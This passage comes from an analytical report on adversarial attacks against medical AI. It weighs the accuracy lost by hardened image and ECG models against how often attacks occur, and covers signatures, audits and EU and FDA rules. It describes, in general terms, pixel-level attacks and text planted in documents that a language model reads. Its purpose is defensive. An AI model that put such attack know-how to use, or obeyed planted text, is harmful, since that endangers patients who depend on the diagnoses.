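GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern, returning no text for 73 of 220 doctors' questions but answering all 220 from patients. It probably used all its output tokens on hidden reasoning before it began to write, rather than withholding information from doctors. Of its 86 blank replies, including some outside the matched pairs, 85 had reached the limit of 2,048 output tokens. The study's software labelled nearly all of the blank replies as blocked by a content filter, and this remains possible because the study did not record why each reply ended. Repeating the questions with a higher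 token limit would be a simple test.

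## Whether the cost is worth paying for patients

Defending a model against adversarial attacks helps patients only if the attacks are common or harmful enough to outweigh the accuracy lost on ordinary cases. Researchers have measured this loss many times, but almost always on stored data.

### How far the clinical evidence reaches

Most of the evidence on the clean-accuracy gap comes from retrospective tests, in which researchers run both models on old scans with known diagnoses. Rodriguez and colleagues used public image collections, and Mouton and colleagues describe their study as retrospective. These tests measure how many answers change, but not whether a doctor would have caught the new errors or treated any patient differently.

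A retrospective test can also make a defense look better than it is. *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks* (Carey) describes a study of 4,346 mammograms from one institution, which Degan Hao and Shandong Wu of the University of Pittsburgh presented at a radiology meeting in 2023. When they trained a network in the usual way on fakes from an image generator, its AUC reached 0.999. They attributed this to "label leakage", which falsely inflates performance. The fakes probably contained traces that gave away their labels. Hao and Wu had to design a different training scheme to get a believable result.

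In the reader studies described earlier, radiologists tried to spot fake mammograms and rated saliency maps, but they did not diagnose the same cases once with help from a hardened model and once with help from an ordinary one. Mouton's group considers it unclear whether doctors would prefer the more accurate model or the one that performs better on poor images, and suggests asking them in realistic clinical settings.

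A trial would assign patients to care with one model or the other and count the missed diagnoses. None of the studies in the earlier sections did this. A trial would need about 610 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in screening sensitivity from 80.5% to 73.8%. If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, that means enrolling roughly 200,000 women in all.

A silent comparison would be more practical. The hospital would run the hardened model in the background while doctors saw only the ordinary model's answers, and researchers would later compare both with the final diagnoses. This would measure the difference in their accuracy on current patients without putting those patients at risk, though it would not show how doctors respond to the hardened model.

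### How common attacks would have to be

Suppose hardening lowers clean accuracy by L points and raises accuracy under attack by G points, and attackers alter a share q of all images. Hardening then raises overall accuracy only if

q · G > (1 − q) · L, or equivalently q > L / (L + G).

Hardening Rodriguez's ResNet-50 for chest X-rays lowered its accuracy on clean images by 7.0 percentage points (L). Under the strongest PGD attack, which apparently changed pixels by up to ten grey levels, the hardened network still classified 61.1% of X-rays correctly. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0.8% under an attack a tenth as large, so the gain from hardening under attack (G) is about 60 points. The break-even share is 7 / 67, or about 10%, so hardening improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about one X-ray in ten.

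The much smaller ResNet-8 lost only 3.4 points and scored 82.1% under the same attack. Its ordinary version scored 15.1% at the smaller budget and presumably less at the larger one. G is therefore between 67 and 82, which puts the break-even share at 4% to 5%.

The same calculation works for other results given earlier. The attacks differed in strength, so the table does not rank the methods.

| Model and data | L | G | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
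|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedeman and Wang, ECG, PhysioNet 2017 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 1% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, ResNet-8, chest X-rays | 3.4 | 67–82 | 4–5% |
| Pramana and colleagues, direct answer, eight image types | 2.7 | 56 | 5% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, ResNet-50, chest X-rays | 7.0 | about 60 | 10% |
| Mouton and colleagues, colon tissue (balanced accuracy) | 12.5 | 57–74 | 14–18% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, ResNet-32, chest X-rays | 12.5 | 73 | 15% |
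| Wiedeman and Wang, ECG, CPSC 2018 | 21.9 | 7.4 | 75% |

An attack rate of even 1% would be extraordinary for a hospital. If attackers altered one X-ray in 10,000, a department that takes 100,000 X-rays would have ten altered ones. The hardened ResNet-50 would classify about six more of those ten correctly than the unhardened model, but it would also misclassify about 7,000 more of the unaltered X-rays.

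### When some errors do more harm than others

The break-even rule counts every error equally. If an error caused by an attack does r times as much harm as an ordinary one, the condition becomes

q > L / (L + r · G).

Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is as bad as ten false alarms. If hardening the ResNet-50 adds only false alarms and attacks cause only missed cases, r is 10 and the break-even share falls to 1.2%. If hardening adds only missed cases and attacks cause only false alarms, r is 0.1 and the share rises to 54%. Rodriguez's group published overall accuracy without sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't tell from the paper where the network falls between these extremes.

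Attackers may also choose the patients who have the most to lose. But if one film in 10,000 is attacked, an error caused by an attack would have to do about 1,170 times as much harm as an ordinary error for hardening the ResNet-50 to reduce overall harm. That ratio is conceivable if the attack hides a treatable cancer and the ordinary errors are false alarms that a radiologist quickly dismisses, but it is hard to believe if the ordinary errors also include missed cancers.

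An average attack rate can also be misleading. A dermatologist might alter half of their photographs to get procedures paid for, while a nearby hospital alters none. An insurer would have good reason to harden a model that reads the dermatologist's photographs, even if attacks are extremely rare in medicine overall.

The gain G also depends on the attacker. If attackers switch to a method that the hardened ResNet-50 resists less well and G falls from 60 to 20, the break-even share rises from 10% to 26%.

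Poor image quality can strengthen the case for hardening a model. If a fifth of colon images were as bad as the artificially degraded ones in Mouton's tests, the break-even share would fall from 14–18% to about 7–9%. Chest X-rays were the exception in those tests, so this adjustment may not apply to Rodriguez's figures.

### What a loss of sensitivity would mean in breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. This gives a sense of how much AI support can improve detection, but the trial did not test adversarial hardening.

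The table uses an assumed rate of 600 cancers that screening could find per 100,000 women screened. Each percentage point of sensitivity therefore changes the number found by six.

| Screening | Sensitivity | Cancers found | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, no AI | 73.8% | 443 | 157 |
| Radiologists with AI | 80.5% | 483 | 117 |
| With AI, after an invented loss of 2 points | 78.5% | 471 | 129 |
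| With AI, after an invented loss of 6.7 points | 73.8% | 443 | 157 |

A 6.7-point loss in sensitivity would therefore cancel the whole gain, about 40 cancers per 100,000 women. Losses of that size are common in studies of hardened image classifiers, although these mostly measure accuracy, not sensitivity.

Radiologists would still find some of the cancers that a hardened model missed, so patients would not bear the full effect of its lower sensitivity. If radiologists found half of them, the model would have to lose 13.4 percentage points of sensitivity to cancel the gain. However, the software in the Swedish trial also helped decide which mammograms a second radiologist read, so a mammogram showing a cancer that the software underrated could also go without a second reading.

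The example also shows how much the benefit of hardening depends on whom an attacker targets. If hardening caused the two-point loss but stopped 60% of attempts to hide a cancer, an attacker would have to target about 20 of the 600 women with cancer before hardening found more cancers than it lost. An attacker who could not tell which women had cancer would have to alter about 3,200 of the 100,000 examinations to include that many women with cancer.

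### Safeguards that leave the model unchanged

A hospital can also make the images harder to alter, without affecting clean accuracy. Access control limits who can change files in the image archive, and who can send images to the model and see its scores, which an attacker could use to refine an attack. It works well against outsiders but does little against insiders who handle images for their work, whom Abtahi considers the most realistic attackers.

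Digital signatures protect the file itself. The scanner computes a short code from all the pixels and signs it with a secret key. Before the model reads the image, a program recomputes the code and checks that it matches the signed one. Changing one pixel by one grey level breaks the match, so the check needs no perturbation limit ε and cannot flag a borderline lesion as an attack. It takes a fraction of a second, far less time than purification.

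Signatures are difficult to use because hospitals also change images for good reasons. Compressing or resizing a scan breaks the signature, so every approved program that changes the scan must check the old signature and add its own. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, supports signatures, but the hospital still has to manage the keys. A signature also proves only that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, so it does not help if the attacker takes the photograph or if someone steals the key. For clinical text, a signature can show who wrote a note but not whether the note is true.

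Audits can catch the kind of fraud that signatures miss, provided that the auditor can get an independent original or re-examine the patient. If a clinic has altered 5% of its images, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only one image in 10,000 is altered, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 for the same chance. Audits work against repeated billing fraud but are unlikely to catch a single act of sabotage.

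Clinician review helps most when the attack is faint noise, which may fool the model but leaves the anatomy in the image unchanged. It helps less when the attacker has altered the anatomy in the image, since the radiologists in Zhou's study missed many of the fakes. Doctors may also defer to a model that reports high confidence. If the model clears normal scans by itself, no clinician reviews them.

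### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act sets accuracy and security rules for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. The European Commission's edition of *Article 15* says these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions for use must declare the accuracy and how the developer measured it. It requires protection against adversarial examples "where appropriate", so a developer could argue that a model accepting only signed scans does not need adversarial training.

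The Commission's edition of *Article 13* also requires the instructions to give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect, based on the developer's tests, and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Neither article requires a comparison with an unhardened model. The maker of a device based on the hardened ResNet-50 could declare 89.9% clean accuracy and 61.1% accuracy under attack without mentioning that ordinary training gave 96.9% clean accuracy. The hospital would then know neither L nor G, and could not work out the break-even share.

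*Annex IV* of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to report how much clean accuracy they gave up for robustness. They must document their decisions about "any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions they chose to meet the Act's requirements. This includes trading accuracy for robustness, but the annex does not require developers to measure the loss. The documentation is also meant for authorities and assessors, not for the hospitals that buy the device.

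These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), updated in October 2026, gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws, including medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards among the reasons for the amendments. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, so developers have no official standard for which attacks to test or how large ε should be.

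The requirements in their present form may never apply to medical devices. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would exempt AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements but allow the Commission to add specific rules later. The European Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 on the reform of the device laws, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

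The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has mostly made recommendations. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well it performs. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* notes that FDA guidance links model evasion, another name for adversarial attack, to cybersecurity threats. The law firm also lists authenticity and integrity among the security objectives that makers of "cyber devices" must address, and signed images serve both.

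The FDA's final cybersecurity guidance (2026) covers device design, labelling and the documents that manufacturers should submit. It is not binding either (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, 2026). Neither document can therefore require a developer to report the clean-accuracy gap, although an FDA reviewer could ask for it when assessing a particular device.

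### Harden every model, or only those at risk?

The main argument for hardening every model is that little is known about how often attacks happen, since a successful attack can look like an ordinary mistake. Wu told Carey that the risk was "relatively low" at the time, partly because few people understood the weakness, but that it could change as hospitals use more of these models. Many hospitals may also use the same model, so an attack that works in one could work in all of them. A developer who waited for the first confirmed attack would have to retrain and retest the model while hospitals kept using the vulnerable version.

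Developers could deal with much of that last problem by testing a hardened version in advance and keeping it in reserve. Patients would then not bear the loss of accuracy until there was a reason to accept it.

The case for hardening models selectively is that the loss of accuracy affects patients from the first day of use, and many attackers have simpler options. Someone who can alter scans in a hospital's archive may be able to swap two patients' scans or edit the written report, and a robust classifier would prevent neither. Hardening is most useful against people who control the model's input but nothing after it, such as a clinic that sends photographs to an insurer or a company that submits scans from its own drug trial. Signatures are weakest there, because the suspect is whoever supplies the image.

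For most hospital imaging, the selective approach looks better on current evidence. The break-even shares are too high, and signatures or access control would stop many of the same attacks without making the model worse. The exception would be a model that loses almost no accuracy when hardened, including on rare diseases and small findings, in a test large enough to detect a loss.

Planting text in the outside documents that a language model reads takes far less skill and access than altering a scan. Defenses against planted text can also lower clean accuracy by less. Sakib's check of planted notes lowered Qwen's clean accuracy by 0.4 points and prevented a loss of roughly 22 points under attack, so it would improve overall accuracy if more than about 2% of records contained planted text. This estimate doesn't count the true notes that the check discards.

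A hospital could also use signatures to decide which model reads an image. The ordinary model would read scans with a valid signature from the hospital's own machines, and the hardened model would read everything else. An attacker might get an altered scan past a detector by changing its pixels, but here the change would invalidate the signature and send the scan to the hardened model. The hospital would have to test and maintain two models, and patients referred from clinics without signing equipment would get the hardened model, which is less accurate, even if their images were unaltered.
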